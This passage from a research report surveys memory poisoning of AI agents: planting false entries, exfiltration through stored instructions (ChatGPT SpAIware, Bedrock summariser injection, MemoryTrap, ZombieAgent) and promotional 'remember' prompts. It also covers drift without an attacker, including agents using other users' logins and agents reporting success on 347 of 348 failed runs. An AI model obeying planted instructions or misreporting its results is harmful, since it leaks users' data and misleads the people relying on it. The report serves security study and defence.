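P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given". The second factor, for example, is the chance that the memory returns the entry in a later session, given that the entry is in the store. The equation is exact if each factor covers only cases that passed the previous stage.

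Pulipaka and colleagues measured all three factors in the sleeper study. For the first, they used 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. Of these pairs, 500 concerned preferences and beliefs, and 200 concerned actions. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. For the other two, they used 400 of the false memories. The table gives the rates for related requests to assistants that write their own memories.

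| Model | Preferences and beliefs: written | Retrieved | Used | Actions: written | Retrieved | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
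| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The models differ most in what they write to memory. Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the false memories about actions, but it acted on such memories 60% of the time once they were in its context. It is protected mostly at the writing stage, which agrees with Leong's results for Anthropic's models. That protection might not help if another program or model wrote the entry.

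Planting a false memory was harder when a separate memory manager wrote the memories. The manager received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, not the document, so the attack had to affect the reply first. The success rate for preferences and beliefs fell to 80.4% for GPT-5.4 and 13.6% for Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers replayed the same conversations through five small models acting as the manager, the share of false memories stored ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

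The researchers also tried some of the attacks on the live websites. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. This confirms that real products can store such memories, but the rates are weak evidence of how often an arbitrary attack would work, because the researchers picked attacks that had succeeded in earlier tests.

Multiplying the rates in the table gives only a rough estimate of how often the full attack succeeds. For preferences and beliefs, the products run from 39% to 78%, close to the 41.0% to 73.9% that Pulipaka and colleagues report for the full attack. For actions, the product for GPT-5.4 is 79%, but the highest full-attack rate they report for any model is 66.0%. GPT-5.4's three stages fail 3%, 2% and 17% of the time, so at most 22% of attacks could fail if all the rates came from the same cases. The stage rates and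 full-attack rates must therefore come from different cases or set-ups.

The formula describes one later session, but a stored entry can act in many. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an attacker gets an entry written with probability 0.8. If it is in the store, the memory returns it and the agent obeys it in 30% of sessions. The chance that it has acted at least once within ten sessions is

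0.8 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 0.78

A stored entry has about a 0.03 chance (0.7¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row. Over ten sessions, the attack's chance of success is therefore limited almost entirely by the 0.8 chance that the entry is written to memory.

This calculation assumes that failure in one session doesn't change the odds in the next, but in practice successes tend to cluster. In the extreme case, 30% of stored entries would work in every session and the rest would never work. The average number of bad sessions would still be 2.4 in ten, but the chance of at least one would be only 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

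In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, attacks succeeded at least once in far fewer runs than they would have if tasks were independent. With Letta and untuned text, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 15.30% of later tasks. Given the lengths of the runs, independence would imply at least one success in roughly 65% of them, but the actual figure was 16.67%. With A-MEM, independence would imply about 75%, and the actual figure was 45.70%. Assuming independence therefore overstates how many users an attack reaches and understates how often it succeeds against those users.

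Letta's design probably explains much of its clustering. An entry in core memory appears in every session, while any other entry appears only when a search retrieves it. In sequences of up to 60 sessions, the success rate for tuned text fell over time in the other four systems but stayed around 15% in Letta.

### Competition in a larger memory

A planted entry competes with more records in a larger memory store. Gao and colleagues tested this with two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, and two models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5. As they increased the store from 50 to 500 records, the corruption rate fell by 11 to 25 percentage points, depending on the system and model, but it was still 38.61% to 44.42% at 500 records. Accuracy without any planted material also fell, by 1 to 8 points, so the extra records were crowding out useful memories as well.

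The search method mattered at least as much as the size. The Mem0 results above come from a search that combined keywords with embeddings. With embeddings alone, about 21% of answers were corrupted at 500 records, and ordinary accuracy was higher too.

The extra records were also weak competitors to the planted entry, because about 90% of them came from other domains and the researchers excluded any that closely resembled the test case. A real user's memory might hold many records on the same subject. In the hospital experiment by Sunil and colleagues, six legitimate records were enough to stop most of the attacks. The subject of the other records may therefore matter more than their number.

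In tests using tuned text and tasks from several domains, Yang and colleagues filled the memory with around 50 past conversations before the attack. Memora returned the planted text in 44.18% of later tasks, down from 74.42% without the conversations. In Letta the figure fell from 55.66% to 7.94%, and the agent never carried out the attacker's aim. The researchers suggest that the existing memories affected what Letta promoted to its core memory. If a system keeps some entries permanently in view, its vulnerability can therefore depend heavily on whether the planted text becomes one of them.

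In this experiment, the attack succeeded in at most 5.32% of later tasks, far below the roughly 40% that Gao and colleagues found. This is probably mainly because Gao and colleagues tested only requests to which the planted entry was relevant, while Yang and colleagues counted everything the agent did afterwards. Even so, the low rate added up over long runs, and with Memora the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45.16% of them.

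The effect of the planted text also depended on whether the memory already had some history. When Yang and colleagues planted the text halfway through a run instead of in the first session, Letta's success rate per later task fell from 46.26% to 6.65%, while Mem0's rose slightly, from 21.02% to 25.00%.

### The original entry and its copies

A planted entry can stay in the store, which Yang and colleagues call persistence, and it can produce new entries, which they call propagation. To tell the two apart, they compared the memory before and after the session in which the agent read the planted text. Any entry that contained the text right after that session counted as an original. Entries that came to contain it in later sessions counted as propagation, including older, harmless entries that the system had rewritten.

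A planted entry can spread through the agent's own behaviour, because the system writes new memories from the record of what the agent did. If the agent follows a false rule, the system stores that action as an example, and the next session may retrieve both the rule and the example. Accidental errors can spread the same way. An attack called MemoryGraft exploits this loop by planting false records of past successes.

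Each later session in which the memory returned planted text falls into one of three groups. Here are the shares for GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Memory system | Untuned: original only | Copies only | Both | Tuned: original only | Copies only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60.28% | 8.01% | 31.71% | 37.16% | 13.29% | 49.55% |
| Graphiti | 81.86% | 5.49% | 12.66% | 62.67% | 17.51% | 19.82% |
| Letta | 77.28% | 1.74% | 20.98% | 46.48% | 0.59% | 52.93% |
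| Mem0 | 78.11% | 0.87% | 21.02% | 53.94% | 4.33% | 41.73% |
| Memora | 62.36% | 6.55% | 31.10% | 47.72% | 12.46% | 39.82% |

With untuned text, persistence accounted for most of the exposure in every system. Copies often appeared beside the original but seldom without it. With tuned text, copies were present in more than half of these sessions in A-MEM, Letta and Memora.

A planted entry may be more dangerous when memory also holds copies of it, because several entries that agree can look like an established practice. Yang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why tuned text spread further and was obeyed more often. But obedience could also produce the copies, since an agent that obeys more often leaves more records of having done so. The benchmark doesn't separate the two explanations.

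Copies also make a planted entry harder to remove. When Gao and colleagues deleted the planted material from the store and ran the retrieval again, more than 90% of the corrupted answers became correct. But their tests included no later sessions in which the entry could have spread. In A-MEM, copies were present in about 40% of the sessions where the memory returned untuned planted text, so deleting only the original would have left the agent exposed in many of those sessions.

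## Memory poisoning in products people use

Most experiments so far ran on agents that researchers set up for testing. Researchers have also planted false entries in commercial products, but they attacked their own accounts and machines. There is much less evidence of anyone using memory poisoning against real people, and the best of it concerns advertising.

### Demonstrations on commercial products

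In 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory feature that was on by default. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, soon tested whether outside content could write to it, and first reported his findings in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* (2024). When he referred to a Google Doc in a conversation, ChatGPT saved each bullet point in the document as a memory and recalled it in a new chat. An uploaded image could also plant memories. ChatGPT at first refused to save anything from web pages, and his workarounds succeeded only some of the time. An injection could also create dozens of false memories at once or delete all the existing ones. ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice, so an attentive user could have caught the change.

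Those entries were mostly false facts. That September, Rehberger published a more serious attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A malicious website made ChatGPT store an instruction to load an image from the attacker's server and include the conversation in the image's address. ChatGPT followed the instruction in every new chat, so the attacker received all of the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies.

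Google's Gemini had some protection against this kind of attack because it generally avoided using sensitive tools, apparently including memory, while it processed outside content. In early 2025, Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* described a document that got around this by telling Gemini to wait for the user's next reply before saving. Gemini then treated the reply as a request to save. It recorded that Rehberger was 102 years old and believed the Earth was flat, and it repeated the false age when he asked about it.

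Gemini also notifies the user when it saves a memory. In 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack that left no sign in the conversation. The team built a travel chatbot on Amazon Bedrock Agents with Amazon's default instructions. A Bedrock agent with memory turned on summarises each session when the session ends and loads the summaries into later sessions as part of its system instructions.

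In the demonstration, the attacker persuades a user to give the chatbot a link to a malicious page. Hidden text on the page targets the summariser, not the live conversation, so the chatbot's answer looks normal, but the summary lists the attacker's instructions along with the user's goals. When the user returns several days later to book a trip, the chatbot makes the booking and also sends the details to the attacker's server, using its tool for reading web pages. An entry like this could last for up to 365 days, the longest that developers can set Bedrock to keep memories.

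Cisco's researchers attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without persuading a model to save anything, in an attack they named MemoryTrap. A user asks Claude Code to set up a software project that someone else wrote, and the agent offers to install the packages the project needs. Once the user approves, an installation script overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into its system prompt, where the model treated them as high-authority instructions.

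The researchers then asked the agent where to store an API key, a secret string of characters that gives a program access to a service. The agent recommended writing the key directly into the project's source code, where anyone with access to the code could read it. It also advised against the usual safer options and gave no warning.

An attacker who can run a script on someone's computer can already steal files or do a lot of other damage, but poisoning the agent's memory is a less conspicuous way to keep influencing the user's work. The demonstration doesn't show how much of the bad advice came from memory alone, because the script also changed a setting that adds text to the agent's context before every prompt.

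Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, said in an April 2026 Help Net Security interview, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, that a single poisoned entry could spread to other users and agents. This claim is broader than Cisco's own account. There, Cisco shows the attack persisting across projects and sessions on one computer, and mentions the spread of insecure practices to teammates only as a possible consequence.

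### What the vendors changed

OpenAI treated false memories and data theft differently. It closed Rehberger's May 2024 report about false memories as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. After he demonstrated data theft in June, OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September. The fix blocked the use of images to steal data, a method he had first reported in April 2023 and OpenAI had already partly blocked in the web version. According to Embrace The Red, a website or document could still write anything to memory.

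*ZombieAgent*, a later demonstration by the security company Radware, shows why the remaining weakness matters. A shared file planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. The instruction was again to leak data, and ChatGPT carried it out before answering any of the user's questions.

Google rated the Gemini attack low in both likelihood and impact. It had not fixed the problem when Rehberger published his findings, but said the product team might still do so. The low likelihood rating is understandable, since the user has to open a malicious document, reply to the summary and miss the notice. The low impact rating is harder to defend, because a false memory can affect a user's later decisions.

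Amazon replied that developers could prevent the Bedrock attack by turning on Guardrails, an optional filter with a policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 had left it off. The team agreed that the filter, together with a built-in check on user input, could stop this attack, and said it had not found a vulnerability in Bedrock itself. The result applies to agents with minimal protection and gives little evidence of how well the filter would handle other attacks.

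Unit 42 later found a way to directly access memory on another Amazon service, Bedrock AgentCore. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, a starter toolkit created permissions that let any agent read and poison the memory of every other agent in the same customer account. Amazon said customers should never use these automatically created permissions in production. The risk therefore falls mainly on customers who keep the defaults after testing.

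Anthropic removed user memories from Claude Code's system prompt in version 2.1.50. This gives a poisoned memory file less authority, but it doesn't stop a script from changing the file. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, including any script that runs with the user's permissions, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. In his post for OWASP, Habler called the change the right fix for the attack path Cisco had found, but warned that other tools may still give memory too much authority.

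The OpenAI and Anthropic changes limited what a stored entry could do, while Amazon's filter could keep an entry from being written. Blocking data leaks doesn't protect against a false fact or preference, because the attacker may not need any data back. For example, an entry that favours one supplier can take effect entirely through the assistant's ordinary advice.

### Companies that promote themselves through memory

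Businesses have tried to plant entries of this kind. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, 2026) describes websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that, when clicked, open the user's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Along with asking for a summary of the page, the request includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

The assistant receives the whole request as if the user had written it, so a safeguard against indirect prompt injection might not catch the instruction. The user can see the full link by hovering over the button, but has little reason to look.

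Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found at least 50 distinct prompts that tried to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. Some tried to plant whole passages of marketing copy. One promoted a web address easily confused with that of a well-known site, and another came from a security vendor.

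The 31 companies planted the entries. Microsoft says every case involved a real company and none involved hackers or scammers. Many of the companies may have used ready-made tools, since Microsoft traced the practice to products such as CiteMET, a free code package that adds these buttons to a website. Sellers presented such tools as a way to build a presence in AI memory. CiteMET's developer told de Wet (*Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, 2026) that the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive.

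An entry that calls a company a trusted source can be hard to classify as true or false, because it is partly a judgement. The stronger objection is that the user never made that judgement. Someone who clicks a button for a summary hasn't agreed to let the company shape later advice. The practice counts as memory poisoning if the entry misleads the assistant about what the user wants.

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the entries or whether any recommendation changed as a result. Its report shows an assistant saving a fictional website as a trusted source, so the method can work. But the report says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce earlier behaviour in Copilot, the company's own assistant. The harms it describes, such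 as a finance chief signing a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation, are hypothetical.

The count is also a poor guide to how common the practice is. It covers links in email, while the buttons are on websites, so it may miss many companies. Microsoft doesn't report how many AI-related links it reviewed, so readers can't tell what proportion were manipulative.

Later accounts sometimes overstate the evidence. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that gives the number of companies as over 50, which is apparently the number of prompts. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) cites the 31 companies as proof that memory poisoning is an operational threat. That is fair for covert promotion, but the companies weren't stealing data or sabotaging anyone's work.

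Researchers also describe demonstrations as if they were attacks on the public. Dash and colleagues list the Gemini and Bedrock cases as real-world incidents alongside Microsoft's report. They file that report under Microsoft Azure, although the links targeted several companies' assistants. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) says that the Gemini attack and similar tests exploit production systems with real users. Rehberger did attack Gemini, a real product, but he poisoned his own memory rather than another user's.

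### How strong the evidence of criminal use is

Practitioners have so far mainly seen demonstrations of memory poisoning, if one threat analyst's account is typical. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT services company Conscia, said that attackers were not yet using it broadly (O'Flaherty, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, November 2026). The Forcepoint case, in which a travel assistant stored a fake booking provider, was a proof of concept (IT Pro, *Trust your AI agents?*, 2026). In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues considered it plausible that adversaries would develop attacks like theirs, but didn't report having seen any.

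One real attack came close to memory poisoning. The security company Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Developers use these text files to give instructions to coding agents. This one was written to make OpenAI's Codex install a package from a known malicious campaign, but Forever's software blocked the attempt. Nobody knows how the file reached the computer, though a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval.

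When Forever's researchers tested the file, Codex followed it in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these attempts used a harmless program in place of the malicious package. Codex first changed its own settings, which apply to the whole computer, so every later session would run the attacker's command. The effect lasts, as with a poisoned memory, but the attack used an instruction file and a settings change rather than a memory entry. This is a single case, reported by a company that sells protection against such attacks. Forever's similar attack on Claude Code, which worked about half the time, was a demonstration by its researchers.

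There is broader evidence that attackers write instructions for agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026) reports that Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source software components, including skills (reusable procedures for agents), between July and October 2026. Of the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or malicious instructions in a tool's description. This figure covers only flagged skills, so it doesn't show how common malicious skills are overall. Users install skills from outside, whereas an agent writes its own memories, but an attacker who can write a malicious skill would probably need few new abilities to try poisoning memory.

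None of these sources documents a criminal who planted a memory entry and profited from it. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a victim would have to notice the bad advice and trace it to an entry that may be months old. Microsoft notes that even users who suspect a problem may not know how to check. Stealing data through memory might leave suspicious network traffic, but if a criminal only steers purchases, the recommendation could be the only visible sign.

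## How memory goes wrong with no attacker

An agent's memory can become wrong or harmful even if everything the agent reads is honest. Lam and colleagues divide memory drift into three kinds. Semantic drift is the loss of detail through repeated rewriting. Procedural drift happens when an agent settles on a poor way of doing a task and its memory reinforces the habit. Goal drift happens when biases that build up in memory pull the agent away from its original instructions. Lam and colleagues class leaks between users as a safety problem, not as drift. Their paper contains no experiments, but other groups have measured most of these failures.

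### Rewriting experience into lessons

Consolidation saves space and should let an agent apply an old lesson to a new task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind MemGhost) tested what happens when a model consolidates its memories repeatedly. The model received only records of tasks it had already solved or correct solutions, so any harm had to come from the way it turned this experience into lessons.

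The lessons often helped at first. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, scores peaked near step 20 and then declined until the test ended at step 100. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a method that extracts reusable workflows scored 0.64 after 8 examples but only 0.20 after 128, the same as an agent with no memory.

The clearest test used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to the same puzzles, updating its memory after each one, and by the tenth round it solved only 52.6% of them. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the body gives 54% as the share it still solved.) When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, it kept solving every puzzle,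 even after 50 rounds.

The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles.

| GPT-5.4's memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The last column probably exaggerates the damage. The researchers chose puzzles that the model could solve without memory, so the first row was bound to be perfect, and the model may have solved some of the hardest by luck. But this can't explain why average accuracy fell by another 16.6 points between the first round and the tenth.

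Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. First, the model groups experiences that don't belong together. When it had to consolidate eight new examples at every step, it often merged lessons from different types of puzzle. When it could choose what to keep, it stored clean examples of all six types, but it needed 568 examples to do so.

Second, a lesson can lose the conditions under which it applies. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, some tasks require the agent to move an object and others to clean the object first. Overgeneralised lessons about one kind of task misled the agent on the other. Across a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, the researchers also compared lessons from the current task alone with lessons accumulated over all tasks so far. The agent scored 203 points lower with the accumulated lessons. Based on a judge model's ratings, overgeneralised lessons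 also built up about five times as fast in the accumulated memory.

Third, lessons can fit past examples too closely. After repeated practice on one family of puzzles, the agent still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

A single bad lesson can do noticeable harm. One stored WebShop workflow made the agent keep clicking to the next page of results when it should have bought something, and deleting that workflow raised the agent's success rate.

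To find which part of the update causes the damage, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and changed only what it could see or do when updating its memory.

| What the model did at each update | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but rewrote none | 64.0% |
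| Only added lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

According to the paper, rewriting is the most damaging step, but the figures don't clearly support this. Letting the model add lessons but not rewrite them gained just 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons gained another 20. Faulty lessons therefore seem to do much of their damage by influencing the next ones. Even the best of these methods did worse than raw records, because the first summary already loses information.

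More capable models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control over their own memory through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent.

| Model | No memory | Peak | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The paper summarises this as a fall to or below the no-memory level, but Sonnet 5 finished eight points above that level. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from memory even at its peak and ended ten points worse off. The falls from the peak somewhat overstate the decline, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck.

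When the researchers padded the prompt to about 790,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), accuracy changed by less than four points, so prompt length doesn't explain the decline.

### Copying old mistakes

An agent can also keep a complete record of each task and use the records of similar tasks as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps if the stored answer is right, but a wrong one can lead to error propagation, in which the mistake carries over into later tasks.

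The study tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks in network traffic. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records in memory and followed one of four rules about what to add.

| What the agent added to memory | EHRAgent: accuracy | AgentDriver: success rate | CIC-IoT Agent: accuracy |
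|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every task | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Tasks that matched the known right answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

EHRAgent did worse when it stored everything than when it stored nothing new. It ended with 2,411 records, nearly all of them its own answers, and most must have been wrong because it got only 13% of its tasks right. With strict selection, it kept 1,012 records and was about three times as accurate. This is an ideal case, because the researchers simulated a careful human reviewer by checking each answer against the correct one, which a working agent usually doesn't have. Strict selection also made little difference to CIC-IoT Agent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

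To isolate the effect of stored errors, the researchers let AgentDriver retrieve the same examples but replaced its own driving paths with the correct ones. With its own paths, the agent did worse from the start, and the gap widened over time when it stored everything. With strict selection, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the correct ones.

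Some simple arithmetic shows how such errors can build up. Suppose that a share p of an agent's memory is wrong, and that each new record is wrong with probability b + c·p. Here b is the agent's error rate when its memory is perfectly accurate, and c is how strongly wrong records lead to new errors. The wrong share stops changing when new records are wrong exactly as often as existing ones:

p = b + c·p, which gives p = b/(1 − c)

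If b is 0.1 and c is 0.6 (both invented), p settles at 0.1/0.4, or 25%. An agent that would make mistakes in 10% of tasks with an accurate memory ends up making them in 25%. The rate eventually rises to 25% if the memory starts out clean and falls to 25% if it starts out very bad. Raising c to 0.8 doubles the long-run rate to 50%.

Reaching that level can take a long time if the agent never deletes anything, because each new record is a smaller share of the whole. If the agent starts with 100 correct records, about 15% of its memory would be wrong at 1,000 records and 21% at 10,000. A short test would therefore underestimate the eventual damage.

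The calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that the agent draws evenly on its whole memory, but real agents retrieve the most similar records. Neither study of copied errors gives a value for c. In the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, storing everything changed both the size and the accuracy of the memory, so the two effects can't be separated.

Errors can also return after someone deletes the entry that caused them. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a loop they call error reproduction. An agent follows a wrong rule, the system records what the agent did, and a model later draws a new rule from that record. The new rule may contain the same error even if the model never saw the original rule. Deleting the original rule leaves both the record and the new rule in place.

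One experiment compared agents that wrote guidance for one task and then discarded it with agents that kept it for later tasks. The agents that discarded it did better in all four settings. Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 54.7% of ALFWorld tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on this benchmark, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. These results don't show that agents carried old errors into new rules, because an agent that keeps bad guidance can do worse just by reusing it.

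Wang and colleagues also looked for the loop by tracing which rules were in the agent's context when it produced the records behind each new rule. They flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. This is consistent with errors reproducing, but if some kinds of task are harder, their rules would tend to be flagged in every generation. The authors acknowledge that their audit can't establish cause or show how fast errors multiply.

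A wrong rule doesn't always do much harm when the agent first uses it. In a small test on 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. The difference between no rules and incorrect rules is about one task.

### Records that used to be right

Checking an entry when the agent stores it doesn't help if the entry is correct then and becomes wrong later. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when software changes without warning. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In one case, the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests", and in another, priority 1 changed from the highest priority to the lowest. Real software has similar inconsistencies. In Todoist, a task manager, priority 1 is the highest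 in some interfaces and the lowest in others.

An agent first completed a task successfully on one version, then did a similar task on the same version or the other one. A comparison group did only the second task. In the first set of tests, the documentation gave a number's range but not its meaning, for instance that priority runs from 1 to 4. Across six models, agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time, largely by guessing. Agents with up-to-date experience always succeeded, but those with outdated experience succeeded only 23% of the time.

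Complete documentation helped agents without experience much more than those with outdated experience. The first group succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, while the second succeeded in 26% to 49%. The second group did best when the tool's definition, visible to the agent, listed the new field, but even then about half of the agents failed. In one run, the agent wrote "attendees" although the definition listed "guests", and the calendar saved the event with no participants.

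The agents failed mainly because they stopped checking the documentation. When only the documentation gave the field names, agents without experience looked them up every time. Experienced agents searched it in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. Many said they already knew the format from the earlier task.

With complete documentation, the agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs, so users would have had little warning. This is partly because the researchers made the services accept outdated requests and ignore any fields they didn't recognise. An error would give the agent a reason to look again. Silent acceptance is plausible, though, since an earlier study found that four of the five production services it tested ignored unknown fields without returning an error.

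In the main experiment, both tasks took place in one conversation, so the agent wasn't strictly using persistent memory. Xu and colleagues found the same failure with memory files, retrieved notes and skills, and found that it grew with the number of earlier tasks. They also found that agents copy good habits. When researchers wrote the earlier task by hand and included a step in which the agent checked its work, later agents copied the check, which removed most of the harm from outdated experience.

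### One user's record in another user's task

An entry in a shared memory store can be right for one user and wrong for another from the moment it is written. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied this problem with login details, where a mix-up could let an agent act in someone else's account. The experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps with 99 users, and pooled 763 past logins in one memory. All the logins were valid, and nobody in the experiment was malicious.

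The researchers separate three stages: another user's login reaches the agent's context, the agent uses it, and the other user's account changes. As with planted entries, the chance of harm is the product of the rates at each stage. At the first stage, the top five notes returned from memory included at least one other user's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task required.

But the agents rarely used these logins. When the notes described earlier sessions, an agent running on DeepSeek used another person's login in none of 60 runs. When the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user, the DeepSeek agent did so in three of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30. Judging a shared memory only by what it retrieves would therefore greatly overstate the immediate risk.

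To make a mistake much more likely, the researchers then replaced the user's login for one app with another person's and presented it, without a name, as the user's saved record. The seven models used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15. The test was deliberately severe, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in practice. When the memory also contained the user's own login, the number of runs with the wrong one fell from 31 to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 0 for Sonnet.

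Much of the problem was that the notes didn't say who owned each login. The researchers compared otherwise identical notes with and without the owner of each login. Across 305 pairs of runs, naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 runs to 1. A summary that drops a name can therefore make a harmless record dangerous, even if what remains is accurate. Recording the wrong owner brought much of the misuse back.

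In 29 runs, an agent used another person's login and still passed AppWorld's official test of task completion. In one of them, DeepSeek bought the right earbuds with someone else's saved card. The count of changed accounts understates the harm, because agents in the wrong Gmail account mostly read the mail. This is a serious breach of privacy, but So and colleagues didn't count it as a change.

### Safer behaviour lost while learning ordinary tasks

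Agents usually decide which lessons to keep by whether the task succeeded. A shortcut that skips a safety check can succeed too, so an agent may learn unsafe habits from harmless work. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, study this under the name agent memory misevolution, which they take from earlier work by Shao and colleagues on agents that write code. They define it as a period in which task performance holds steady or improves while trustworthiness declines:

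d/dt E[r_task] ≥ 0 while d/dt E[r_trust] < 0

Here E[r_task] is the agent's expected score on its tasks and E[r_trust] is its expected score for trustworthy behaviour. d/dt is the rate at which each score changes as the agent learns.

To measure this, the researchers let agents learn from ordinary problems in science, mathematics, tool use and coding, telling them only whether each answer was right. After each stage, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on separate questions about safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness, though not every topic covered all five. The table gives the share of acceptable answers before learning and after the last stage, for three existing ways of managing memory.

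| Model and memory method | Science | Mathematics | Tool use | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Dynamic Cheatsheet | 71.4% → 78.2% | 68.3% → 66.7% | 66.4% → 60.4% | 78.7% → 80.0% |
| GPT-5.2, Memento | 75.3% → 79.5% | 68.4% → 66.9% | 61.1% → 64.4% | 79.2% → 80.5% |
| GPT-5.2, ReasoningBank | 81.3% → 79.8% | 69.0% → 67.3% | 75.8% → 58.1% | 84.6% → 84.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, Dynamic Cheatsheet | 75.3% → 81.5% | 60.9% → 55.3% | 69.8% → 67.8% | 39.7% → 39.0% |
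| Qwen3-32B, Memento | 79.0% → 77.4% | 59.7% → 55.7% | 70.1% → 69.1% | 40.3% → 39.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, ReasoningBank | 80.2% → 79.9% | 55.0% → 50.7% | 77.5% → 76.2% | 46.2% → 39.5% |

The paper's abstract describes an overall decline, and scores fell in 18 of these 24 comparisons, including all six in mathematics. But many of the changes are only a point or two, which could easily be noise in tests of 298 to 946 questions, and some of the increases in science are larger than most of the falls.

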